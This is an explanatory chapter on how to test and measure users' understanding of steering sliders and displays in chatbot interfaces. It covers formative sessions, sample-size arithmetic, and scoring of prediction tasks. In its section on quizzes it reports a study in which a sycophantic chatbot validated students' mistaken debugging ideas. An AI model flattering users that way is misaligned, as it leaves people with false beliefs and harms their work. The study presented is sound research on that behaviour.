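Some people don't know where to start. They may type requests for ten minutes without touching the slider, or look at a list of features and ask what they should do. One participant in the DimSteer study was "a little confused as to what to ask" for before seeing the sliders, and then chose to try "Vividness" and "Sensory". Most of the 16 participants said they wouldn't have thought to request the changes the sliders offered. A few well-chosen controls can therefore give people ideas, and ready-made personas might do the same.

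A tester can accidentally hide the fact that users don't know what to explore. Kerrigan and colleagues gave participants example questions, such as which features go with the model predicting "Sports". That helps people get started in a short session, but users at home won't have the questions unless the designers put them in the interface.

Finally, people may judge a slider without having seen the output at 0. A person who sets the luxury slider to 60, gets an expensive hotel and says "It works" doesn't know what the chatbot would have suggested at 0. The tester should note whether people move the slider back to 0 on their own. If they rarely do, the interface should probably show the unsteered reply beside the steered one.

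People seem to use comparisons when they have them. DimSteer can mark the differences between the current draft and the unsteered one. Thirteen of the 16 participants used this view, and nine kept it open throughout the slider tasks. But it also marks any wording that changed by chance. Panigrahi and August's interface highlights only sentences that differ substantially from the previous version, which should remove some of this noise. Li and colleagues' tool generates replies at several steering strengths and shows them together, so the user can look for a trend. Even so, one of their participants remarked that people sometimes needed several attempts to learn anything useful from steering.

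### Logging problems and changing the design

The tester should log each problem on the day, with the prompt, the slider setting and the exact reply. Without the reply, nobody can later check whether the participant was wrong about the system or had noticed a real side effect. Each problem also needs a severity rating, so that the team knows what to fix first. For these interfaces, a false belief can be worse than getting stuck, which ordinary usability testing tends to treat as the worst outcome, because a person with a false belief carries on without noticing the problem. A simple scale is 3 for a false belief that would lead to wrong predictions, 2 for getting stuck or missing the control, and 1 for a delay or annoyance.

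Part of a log for the luxury slider might look like this, with invented entries:

| What happened | Severity | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the slider to 40 and expected gifts at about $40 | 3 | The number looks like a price | Remove the number and show sample text from both ends |
| Moved from 20 to 30 and credited the slider with a switch from scarves to candles | 3 | Replies vary by chance | Show three replies at each setting |
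| Typed requests for ten minutes and never used the slider | 2 | Didn't know what to try | Offer two or three starting points |
| Took a while to get back to exactly 0 | 1 | No reset button | Add one |

In Kerrigan and colleagues' sessions, participants didn't find it obvious how to rank features by the model's error rate, which clickable column headings might fix. They also wanted to see whole articles, because the tool showed only a few words around the one that had activated a feature most. From such a snippet, they couldn't tell whether the model had misclassified an article or the article had the wrong label in the dataset. If someone copied the snippet into the tool's test box, the feature might respond differently, because its activation also depends on words outside the snippet. This problem would rate a 3 on the scale above, because it could give a user a false belief about the feature.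 Some participants also doubted the quality of the features, which changing the interface wouldn't fix.

Testers need to work out whether a complaint is about the screen or the control. In Panigrahi and August's study, 10 of the 16 participants thought the five levels of language complexity should be more distinct, and six of them said that neighbouring levels at the ends of the slider felt much the same. The instructions behind the levels asked for text for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher, so it isn't surprising that people struggled to tell them apart.

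Participants had said that simpler text should have less jargon, less information and fewer words, so Panigrahi and August then generated answers to 98 science questions at five levels of complexity and checked whether all three rose with the level. With GPT-5 mini, the model from the user study, jargon rose at every step for only 13% of the questions. The figure was 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, the best model on this measure. When the researchers widened the range of audiences to run from a child to an expert, these figures rose to 27% and 80%.

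Measurements like these are a good way to follow up a complaint, but they don't fully explain this one. Participants found levels 1 and 2 hard to tell apart, even though GPT-5 mini increased the jargon from level 1 to level 2 for 88% of the questions. A change in the right direction can be too small to notice, and Panigrahi and August say they don't know how large it has to be. They tested the wider range only on models, so they would need another round of sessions to find out whether people can tell the new levels apart.

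A retest should use new participants, because people who have learned the interface can't show how a newcomer would read it. Keeping the same tasks makes it easier to see whether a problem has gone and whether the fix has caused another. If the team has changed the control itself, it needs a new answer key before retesting. If it changes the label, the display and the control at once, it won't know which change helped, though that may be acceptable when the problems are severe.

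### Problems that participants find by themselves

Open tasks can uncover faults that nobody on the team thought to look for. A good example is Chen and colleagues' study of TalkTuner, the prototype that shows people the chatbot's estimates of them. It ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The researchers trained probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. The screen showed each estimate with a confidence percentage, starting from "unknown". Users could click arrows to pin an estimate at 0% or 100%, and the chatbot would then rewrite its answer. The researchers trained separate probes for these controls because the probes that were best at estimating an attribute were less effective at changing the replies.

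The 19 participants (11 women and 8 men) used three versions of the interface: a plain chatbot, one with the display added, and one with both the display and the controls. With each version, they asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's party, a holiday itinerary or an exercise plan. The instructions asked them to mention at least two things that mattered to them, such as their personal style or the length of the trip. This gave the model something to base its estimate on while leaving the conversation open. Participants could think aloud as they worked, and an interview followed.

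After six turns of conversation, the display was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. The same probes had been right 94% to 98% of the time on computer-generated conversations that Chen and colleagues held back from training. The researchers couldn't check the display's estimates of socioeconomic status because they hadn't asked participants about it.

Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. It rose steadily during conversations with men, but much less with women. Chen and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that the difference may not be statistically significant. The transcripts are more informative than the averages. The display showed a man with little schooling when one woman asked for camping ideas and when another said she didn't own any dresses. It changed another user's gender from female to male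 after she mentioned that she enjoyed outdoor activities. These errors suggest a specific fault, which the developers could test for by writing pairs of conversations that differ only in such a remark.

Sometimes the display was wrong about the user but still showed how the chatbot was treating them. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the model had classified him as a woman. That estimate was wrong, but it was useful for predicting the chatbot's replies. The 78% figure measures how often the display matched the user, but someone who wants to predict the next reply needs to know how often it matches the chatbot's behaviour.

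Nearly half the participants used the interface to find biased replies. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot planned only eight days. Chen and colleagues hadn't expected that kind of bias. Another participant got much shorter answers after changing the education or socioeconomic setting. Three others got more detailed answers when they set the gender to male, and one woman was sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile.

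These are good leads, but each comes from only a few replies. A chatbot might plan eight days instead of ten by chance, and people who have just clicked a control marked "gender" are looking for differences. The claim about more detailed answers is better supported than the one about the Maldives, because three people noticed it separately. It is also easy to check by generating 50 replies at each setting and comparing their lengths.

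The sessions also revealed reactions that an error log would miss. Five participants felt uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and one pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". Participants also suggested more detailed categories, including non-binary gender. Chen and colleagues had tried to include a non-binary category but dropped it because the generated training conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. A team can't always act on a good suggestion by changing the screen, since the model may have no reliable direction for what people want.

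### What these sessions can't settle

Formative sessions are good at showing that a problem exists but bad at showing how common it is, because they have few participants and the tester may step in at any point. For the same reasons, a problem may still be there even if no one runs into it in the next round.

It is also hard to tell why people improve during a session. Labarta and colleagues' participants needed 2.1 attempts on average to correct the first kind of mistake and 1.5 for the second. But the tasks always came in the same order, and most participants found the second one easier, so they may have improved without understanding steering any better. The researchers are similarly cautious about their finding that people reasoned more about causes once they had the sliders, because by then participants had also spent longer with the tool.

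Easy tasks can also hide differences between designs. All eight participants corrected both kinds of mistake, so the study couldn't have detected a difference between a good version of the tool and a mediocre one. One participant questioned whether steering would help beyond such obvious cases and asked for a problem they couldn't have worked out on their own.

High usability ratings at the end of a session don't show that participants understood the system. Kerrigan and colleagues' five participants gave SAEfarer an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "Good", but some had trouble reproducing the behaviour of the features they were studying. The researchers also note that they didn't test people without a background in the subject or study longer-term use.

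Thinking aloud does not measure understanding either. Some people can accurately predict what a slider will do without being able to explain it, while others explain it fluently and then predict the wrong thing. To tell these people apart, the tester has to ask everyone for predictions on the same items and score them against the answer key.

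## How many people a formative round needs

A round of sessions can reveal a problem only if a participant runs into it, so the number of people needed depends on how common the problems are. Usability testers have a formula for this, and a well-known rule of thumb that five people are enough. Both come from testing ordinary software, which behaves the same way for everyone, whereas a steered model can respond differently to each participant.

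### The formula

Suppose each person has a probability p of running into a certain problem, such as coming to believe that the luxury slider hides products above a certain price. The chance that one person avoids it is 1 − p. If the participants don't influence each other, the chance that all n of them avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person runs into it is therefore:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

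If each participant has a 31% chance of revealing a problem, the probability that all five miss it is 0.69^5, or about 0.16, so a round of five has an 84% chance of revealing it. If each participant's chance is 10%, a round of five has only a 41% chance.

| Share of people who run into the problem (p) | 5 people | 9 people | 18 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 87% | 98% |
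| 0.10 | 41% | 61% | 85% |
| 0.03 | 14% | 24% | 42% |

A team can't know before the test what share of users a problem will affect. In *Why you only need to test with five users (explained)*, the research firm MeasuringU suggests deciding how rare a problem the team wants to be able to catch, and how likely it wants to be to catch it. If a problem affects 20% of users, testing nine people gives at least an 85% chance of seeing it, and testing 13 gives about a 95% chance.

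### Where the number five comes from

If a design has N problems and one person has the same probability p of finding each, then n people will find N × (1 − (1 − p)^n) of them on average. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted this curve to data from 11 studies and got an average p of 0.31. Only five of the studies were user tests. In the other six, evaluators checked the interface against a list of usability principles, so the well-known 31% partly measures how often evaluators find problems.

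The chance that one user reveals a given problem (p) also varies a lot around the average. In user tests of a calendar, a word processor and an outliner, p was between 0.26 and 0.32. In a test of an office package that combined several programs, it was 0.12, which means that five people would find about 47% of the problems.

Robert Virzi reached a similar rule in 1992. His values of p ran from 0.32 to 0.42, according to the consultancy Human Factors International, so four or five people would find about 80% of the problems. He also found that user tests were much more likely to catch severe problems than minor ones. This finding is less reassuring for steering interfaces, where the most severe problems are false beliefs that may not be visible in a test.

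The rule became popular through a short web column by Nielsen (2000), *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*. He wrote that the best results come from testing no more than five people at a time and running as many small tests as the budget allows. People often remember the limit of five but forget the advice to run many tests.

### Why five people may find much less

Jared Spool's team tested an online music shop with people who regularly bought music online. Perfetti reports in *Eight is Not Enough* that 18 users ran into 247 obstacles to buying a CD, and that the first five users found only 35%. The team was still finding more than five new obstacles with each person, and estimated that the site had over 600.

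The 35% seems to be a share of the 247 obstacles, because a share of the estimated 600 would leave too few for the later users to discover. In that case the first five people found about 86 obstacles, or 14% of the estimated total. The formula gives the same result when p is 0.03. Perfetti attributes the low share to shoppers wanting different things and approaching the site in their own ways, whereas older tests had confined people to a few activities. A chatbot with a slider is at least as open-ended as a music shop, since people can type anything.

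The share of problems found also varies widely between groups of five. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), Faulkner had 60 people test the same system, then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. A team that tests only five people can't tell whether they found nearly all the problems or only about half.

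The formula also uses one value of p for every problem, but Nielsen and Landauer's own data suggest that p varies between problems. In the office package, 15 people found 145 problems, and 76 of those were each found by only one person. If every problem had had the fitted p of 0.12, only about 50 would have been found by just one person.

When some problems are much harder to find than others, the average detection rate overstates how many a round will find. Suppose a design has 20 problems, and each participant has a 57% chance of running into each of the first ten and a 5% chance for each of the rest. The average is 31%, which implies that five people would find 84% of the problems. But they would find almost all of the first ten and only about two of the others, which is about 12 out of 20, or 61%.

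The team may not notice the shortfall. Nielsen and Landauer offer a way to estimate p from a team's own sessions:

p = 2 − (problems found by an average pair / problems found by an average person)

Dividing the number of problems an average person finds by p then gives the estimated total. In this example, one person finds 6.2 problems on average and a pair finds 9.1, so the estimated p is 0.53 and the estimated total is about 12. The team would conclude that its five participants had found nearly everything, when eight problems remained. The estimated total is too low because common problems turn up repeatedly and dominate the count.

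A small round can still be useful. According to MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, five people reveal 85% of the obvious problems, meaning those that affect more than a third of users, but only a few of the others. This applies only to the kinds of people and tasks in the test.

### Several small rounds

Nielsen answers the objection that five people miss too much by recommending that teams test more than once. With a budget for 15 participants, he would run three rounds of five and fix the design after each.

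Splitting fifteen participants into three rounds lets the later rounds test the fixes, which can fail or cause new problems. People in later rounds may also get far enough to meet deeper problems that superficial ones had hidden. Splitting doesn't help to find the original problems, because fifteen people have the same chance of running into an unfixed problem in one round or three.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a design starts with 20 problems, the team fixes every problem it finds, and one fix in four creates a new problem that is as hard to find as the old ones. After the last fixes, this many problems remain on average:

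| p for every problem | One round of 15 | Three rounds of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 7 |

Nielsen's reply is a good one when problems are common enough for five people to find, because small rounds are then much better. It is weak for rare problems, because each round misses most of them, including most of the faults in the last set of fixes, and the advantage of small rounds almost disappears.

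The best size for a round also depends on the cost of changing the design. Nielsen and Landauer estimated that a fairly large project got the most benefit for its money with about three test users per round, or about seven if each new version cost an extra $20,000. Rewording a slider's label takes almost no work, so a team can do it after testing three or four people. It makes sense to test more people before replacing the direction behind the slider, because that requires a new answer key.

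Nielsen also limits his rule to people who will use the product in similar ways. For two very different groups he recommends three or four people from each, and for three or more groups, three from each. An interface for lay users may well have two such groups, people who use chatbots every day and people who hardly ever do.

### When the output differs each time

A badly labelled button is badly labelled for everyone who sees it. A side effect of steering may appear in one person's session and not in the next, so it is useful to split p into two parts:

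p = chance that the side effect appears in a session × chance that a person who gets it is misled

Suppose the luxury slider sometimes makes the prose grander, and 31% of the people who see this wrongly conclude that the slider controls formality. If the prose became grander in every session, five people would have an 84% chance of revealing the problem. If it becomes grander in only one session in three, p, the chance that any one person reveals the problem, falls to about 0.10. Five people then have only about a 41% chance of revealing it, and the team needs about 18 people for an 85% chance.

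Even that estimate assumes that the tester notices every false belief. Nielsen and Landauer point out that finding a problem requires a participant to experience it and the experimenter to realize that they have. If the tester catches only half of these false beliefs, p halves again and the team needs about 36 people. Asking participants what they expect before each reply takes little effort and can help the tester catch more false beliefs in a small round.

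Steering can cause many side effects that appear in some replies and not others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, in each of three open models. An AI judge scored the replies on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others by a detectable amount, but the median change was only 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. A participant who reads a handful of replies will miss most changes of that size.

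The choice of prompts also matters, because a side effect can show up only when a prompt gives the affected behaviour a chance to appear. A slider that makes the model less willing to admit uncertainty, for example, will seem harmless to someone who asks for a poem. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of prompts, from vague requests and coding problems to angry messages and borderline-harmful questions.

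Steering a model sometimes fails to produce the intended effect. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved the model's relative preference between two possible answers in the wrong direction for 29% to 43% of test samples, and for around half on the datasets that were hardest to steer. Such shifts don't always change the reply, so these figures probably overstate what users would see. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded unless the steering was so strong that it often spoiled the text. Two participants using different prompts could therefore reasonably form opposite ideas of the same slider.

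Longer sessions help when a side effect appears at random. If it appears in one reply in eight, a participant has a 33% chance of seeing it in three replies and a 66% chance in eight. Suppose it misleads 31% of the people who see it. For an 85% chance of observing at least one misled participant, the tester then needs 18 people who each see three replies, or nine who each see eight. When the effect depends on the prompt, more replies to the same request won't help, and the tester should set a wider variety of tasks.

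Randomness can also affect the controls. In one version of Bo and colleagues' chatbot, a calibration step replaced the slider. It showed people two replies written at different steering strengths, asked which they preferred, moved both strengths towards the preferred one, and repeated this two or three times. One of the 14 participants, P2, ended up at −75, well towards "budget", and then kept asking the chatbot for designer options. Bo and colleagues attribute this to the coarse procedure, but an unlucky pair of replies could have had the same effect. If one person in 14 has this problem, a round of five has only a 31% chance of including anyone who does.

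Teams can at least record what each participant encountered. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed four of their own studies of in-car assistants and image generators, and found that they often couldn't tell whether people were struggling with the interface or with an odd output. In one study, participants blamed unexpected images on their own "bad writing". Park and colleagues recommend logging prompts, outputs and delays, and marking known system failures in the log.

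For a steering interface, the log should also record which participants saw each known side effect. If a side effect such as grander prose misled none of five participants, but only one of them saw it, the round has hardly tested whether it misleads people.

### Showing everyone the awkward cases

Showing every participant some fixed, pre-generated outputs that include the known awkward cases is cheaper than recruiting 18 people. For the luxury slider, these might be a camping reply with grander prose, a request for luxury goods with the slider set to "budget", and a reply that barely changes when the slider moves. Since everyone sees the side effect, p goes back up from 0.10 to 0.31, and five people again have an 84% chance of revealing the misunderstanding.

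The team can take most of these cases from its answer key and look for others by running the slider on Ong and colleagues' six kinds of prompt. Teams with access to the model's internals may also be able to predict side effects. Using only unsteered text, Ong and colleagues predicted whether a side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and were right in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged. Comparing the steering directions worked much worse, explaining at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

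The fixed outputs should come after the open exploration, so they don't affect what people try on their own. As in the other tasks, the tester can ask people to predict each reply before revealing it. Everyone should see the same replies, unlike in the rest of a prototype with stored outputs, where replies are chosen at random.

Fixed cases make the control seem to misbehave more often than it does, so the tester should explain at the end that the examples were chosen because they were awkward. They also cover only the problems the team already knows about. Park and colleagues found that tightly controlled prototypes gave more consistent sessions but left people less room to explore. Exploration is how participants in the TalkTuner study found a bias that its designers hadn't expected. A sensible split for an hour-long session might therefore be 40 minutes on the live system and 20 on the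 fixed cases.

The formula gives the number of people a team needs to find a problem, not the number it needs to measure how well a design works. Showing that a new label is better than the old one, for example, would take a larger test, planned around statistical power.

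## Measuring whether users can predict the system

Once a design has stopped changing, the team needs to measure how well people understand it, which it can do by scoring their predictions against the answer key. User studies of steering tools often leave this out. Mallavarapu and Gu's study of DimSteer focused on effort, control, preference, and whether the sliders offered changes that people wanted but hadn't put into words. Everyone had the same sliders for four shared prompts, so the researchers could have added prediction questions with little extra work.

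### Six kinds of question

Suppose an email-drafting assistant has a formality slider that runs from −100 to 100. A user might need to predict at least six things about it.

| Kind | Sample question | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | The slider is at 50 and you ask for an email declining a party invitation. How formal will it be, from 1 to 10? | Misjudging how strong the slider is |
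| Counterfactual | Here is the email the assistant wrote at 0. What would be different at 50? | Crediting the slider with things that came from the prompt |
| Inverse | Here are three emails written at the same setting. Was it −50, 0 or 50? | Not knowing where to put the slider to get a result |
| Side effect | You move the slider from 0 to 100. Will the email get longer, get shorter or stay about the same length? | Believing that only the labelled quality changes |
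| Transfer | You ask for a bedtime story instead of an email. What will 50 do to it? | Remembering examples without learning how the slider works |
| Limit | Is there a point where moving the slider further stops making a difference, or spoils the text? Where? | Assuming that further always means more |

Forward questions are the easiest to write. In Karny and colleagues' 2025 study, participants predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly a chatbot would show each of eight traits. They had written the chatbot's system prompts themselves, so some had harder predictions to make than others. Giving every participant the same prompts avoids this.

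Asking users to predict a single score also works only if the replies at a setting are fairly similar. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a test of feature steering on two Llama models, scored the effect of steering from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The scores clustered at the two ends, so an average of 3 would describe hardly any of the replies. If a formality slider behaves this way, it is better to ask users how many emails out of ten will be formal.

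Researchers use the term "counterfactual simulation" for two tasks. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of how people understand explanations of AI, the user changes one attribute of a case to make the AI give a different prediction. In other studies, the researcher changes the case and the user predicts the result. For a slider, the first task is like an inverse question, because the user starts from the output they want and must find the setting.

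Inverse questions, which ask which setting produced an output, are close to what people do with a slider, but they can be unfair. If emails at 50 and 100 are equally formal, nobody can tell which setting produced one, and the scorer should accept either answer. A single email may also be unusual for its setting, so it is better to show several from the same setting.

Side effects matter most when users can't see them in the reply. *Mind the Performance Gap* found that steering cut the smaller model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 64.1% to 46.3%, and the larger model's from 85.5% to 73.4%. Asking for the same behaviour in the prompt did not lower accuracy. Someone who liked the tone could use a steering slider for weeks and never notice that more of the answers were wrong. To test for this, researchers could ask users whether the assistant's chance of getting a historical date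 right is higher, lower or the same with the slider at 100 compared with 0.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) gives good reasons for asking limit and transfer questions. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and more often repeated text or strayed from the request. Steering worked well for personality traits but badly for imitating public figures and for precise formatting. Someone who has learned to use a formality slider may therefore expect too much of a "Write like Churchill" slider, and a transfer question about a new control would reveal this.

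### Quizzes and teach-back

A true/false quiz is quicker to answer than a set of predictions, and it can cover beliefs that no single prediction would test. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used one to study the effects of sycophancy. Twenty-four undergraduates debugged two machine-learning models, one with a chatbot that validated their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that tended to correct them. Before and after using each chatbot, they judged 12 statements about the task, such as "the data loading code contains a misstep". They answered on a slider from −100 (confident it is false) through 0 (unsure) to 100 (confident it is true).

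The researchers based the statements on pilot participants' correct and incorrect beliefs. A design team can do the same with its notes from formative sessions. Half of the statements for each task were false, so someone who agreed with everything would have scored no better than chance.

The researchers flipped the sign of the ratings for false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief. They then scored the quiz in two ways, by averaging the ratings and by counting how many were above 0. In their regression, the average rating was about 22 points lower after the sycophantic chatbot than after the corrective one, though the gap was much smaller among people who used chatbots a lot. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly.

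The two scores can disagree because the count doesn't reflect how strongly people believe something. A belief that moves from −80 to −10 gains 70 points, which raises the average, but it still counts as wrong. Beliefs that started out wrong improved significantly with the corrective chatbot but not with the sycophantic one, and a researcher who had only counted correct answers would have missed this effect.

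The quiz was about debugging, so a good score would not show that someone understood the chatbot. Most participants didn't understand it, since only 7 of the 24 described a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. One participant said that chatbots in general should correct you if you are wrong, so "If I state a wrong idea, this chatbot will usually correct me" would have been a good statement for a quiz about the system.

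For the formality slider, a false statement might be "After I put the slider back to 0, new emails will still be a bit more formal", and a true one "Two emails written at the same setting can differ in formality". Testers also need statements about what the interface displays. One version of the budget–luxury chatbot by Bo and colleagues set the steering strength from the user's messages and showed it as a percentage, such as "40% budget". Many people would probably accept the false statement "Four in ten suggestions will be cheap" about that display.

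Unlike a quiz, the explanation task from the formative sessions, also called a teach-back, can reveal beliefs the team didn't anticipate. To score it, the team writes a checklist in advance, with points such as "the effect levels off past 50" and "the setting affects only new emails". Two people who don't know which design a participant used then mark the explanations separately.

A fluent explanation doesn't guarantee good predictions, so the team can also give the explanations to people who have never seen the slider and test how well they predict its effects.

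### Scoring the answers

The simplest score for multiple-choice questions is the share of correct answers, but it needs to be compared with guessing. On a 12-question test with two options per question, 19% of people who guess will get at least 8 right and 2% will get at least 10, so it takes 10 correct answers to make guessing an unlikely explanation. With four options, 7 correct answers are enough, because only 1% of people who guess will get that many.

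People may predict the system better than chance without having learned anything from the interface. If a slider is labeled "formality", for example, anyone who reads the label will say that an email at 100 is more formal than one at 0. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a similar problem in tests of explanations, where it is hard to ensure that people use the explanation and not their knowledge of the world. The team therefore needs a baseline group who answer the same questions after seeing only the slider and its label.

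Suppose the baseline group gets 60% right and people who have used the slider get 70%. The gain is 10 points out of a possible 40. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide one by the other:

normalized gain = (accuracy with help − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of users' predictions from 60% to 70%, dividing the gain by the room left for improvement gives 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. This formula has been used to judge models' explanations, with other language models making the predictions, but it works for people too. It makes results from easy and hard sets of questions easier to compare. It is unreliable when the baseline is very high, because at 95% a gain of one point, which could easily be luck, counts as 20%.

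When people predict numbers, the team can use correlation, bias and calibration error. Suppose raters score the assistant's emails for formality from 1 to 10, and the averages at four settings are 3, 5, 6 and 6. Two users predict them:

| | −50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | Correlation | Bias | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | | | |
| User A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0.90 | +1.0 | 2.35 |
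| User B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.71 |

Correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the measured values, whatever their size. Bias is the average of prediction minus measurement. Calibration error is the typical size of a miss, computed as a root mean square:

calibration error = √(average of (prediction − measurement)²)

User A's predictions are off by −1, −1, 2 and 4. The squares are 1, 1, 4 and 16, their average is 5.5, and the square root of that is 2.35. User B's predictions are off by 1, 0, −1 and 0, which gives √0.5 = 0.71.

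B's predictions are more accurate than A's, even though A's correlation is slightly higher. A ranks the settings correctly by formality but overestimates how much the slider changes it. A would set the slider to 100 expecting an extremely formal email and get one rated 6, while B is never wrong by more than a point. The bias score understates A's error because A's guesses are too low on the left of the slider and too high on the right, so the errors partly cancel out.

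The squared error can be split into three parts, where "spread" means the standard deviation:

error² = bias² + (spread of predictions − spread of measurements)² + 2 × (spread of predictions) × (spread of measurements) × (1 − correlation)

For A this comes to 5.5 = 1.0 + 3.75 + 0.75. About two-thirds of A's error comes from overestimating the slider's effect. A user like A already knows which way the slider works, so the designer needs to show how strong it is.

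Someone who answered 5 every time would have a calibration error of 1.22, about half of A's, without knowing which end of the slider is formal. Their correlation would be undefined because their predictions never change, so it is best to report calibration error and correlation together.

Some of A's error may also come from using the scale differently from the raters. A might know exactly what an email at 100 looks like but call it a 10. Showing everyone sample emails that the raters scored 2, 5 and 8 should reduce this error.

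The same objection applies to the 246-person study by Karny and colleagues. They calculated calibration error over six traits by dividing participants' ratings, which ran from −10 to 10, by ten and comparing them with the chart's rescaled readings. The instruction was only to rate the "activation level" of each trait, so a participant's 10 could easily mean something different from the chart's maximum. It also didn't specify which part of the conversation to rate. The researchers compared the ratings with the readings at the start, at the end and on average, and treated the average as the main measure. That is sensible, but asking participants about the whole conversation would have been better.

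Other questions ask for a probability, such as "How likely is it that the email at 50 will start with 'Dear'?" The Brier score is a standard way to score the answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If a user says 80% and the email starts with "Dear", the score is 0.2² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.8² = 0.64.

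Because replies vary, even someone who knows the system perfectly won't score 0. If 70% of emails at that setting start with "Dear", a user who states the probability p can expect to score:

expected Brier score = (p − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3

The expected score is 0.21 for the correct answer of 70%, 0.22 for 80%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for complete certainty. These differences are small, so a test that scores each prediction against a single email needs many questions. A team that has measured the true rate of 70% can remove the effect of chance by using only the first part of the formula.

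The Brier score rewards people for stating what they really believe, but the averaged confidence rating in the sycophancy study rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true would honestly rate it 40 on the scale from −100 to 100. Their expected score is 0.4 times the rating they give, so they would do better by answering 100. This probably did little harm in a study with a fixed payment, but it would matter if the best score won a prize.

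### Predicting with and without help

Researchers often test whether an explanation or a display helps by having people make predictions without it, and then again with it. This two-phase design goes back to *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020). Its 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, predicted the outputs of two small AI classifiers. One classifier judged whether a film review was positive, and the other judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

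In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the classifier's output, then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output on the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the classifier's output and an altered version of the case, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

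Many explanations reveal the output they explain, so Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test cases. They also chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Otherwise, people could have scored well by giving the true answer and ignoring the classifier. Participants had to answer every question, because letting them skip some would favour explanations that cover only a few cases well.

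Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which lists the parts of the input that pushed the output one way or the other, raised people's accuracy at predicting the income classifier by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 percentage points. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation worked. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they would answer correctly. For the film reviews, the estimated change in accuracy for each extra rating point was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

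Hase and Bansal go too far in attributing any improvement between the phases to the explanations. Participants had also studied the examples twice and answered the questions twice, and nobody repeated the test without explanations to show how much repetition alone would help.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the design to test whether GPT-4's explanations of its own answers help people predict its behavior. The 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models frequently. In each trial, they saw a yes/no question, the answer from "the robot", and an altered version of the question. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the robot had said no. The altered question was whether they could if modified to the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

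Participants guessed the robot's answer to the altered question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a short reason. In the second phase, they also saw the model's explanation. The instructions stressed that they should predict the robot's answer even if they thought it was wrong. Participants who had no idea had to guess and choose the lowest confidence rating, which makes it easier to separate guesses from real predictions.

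With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each phase had about 700 questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly five points on the difference if the answers are independent. The explanations may therefore not have improved accuracy.

The result also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. They made four kinds of alteration using fixed rules, and had three language models write other follow-up questions freely. Each type had 100 questions.

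| Alteration | Example | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added fact | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" | 76% | 82% | 25% |
| Related word | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% | 17% |
| Different quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% | 11% |
| Reversed assumption | The modified Oscars | 36% | 40% | 6% |
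| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% | 2% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% | 0% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% | −5% |

A researcher who had used only added facts would have concluded that explanations remove a quarter of people's mistakes, while one who had used only GPT-3.5's questions would have concluded that they do slight harm. Differences of a few points between rows are probably noise, since each row has only 100 questions, but the variation in the baseline, from 36% to 82%, is not.

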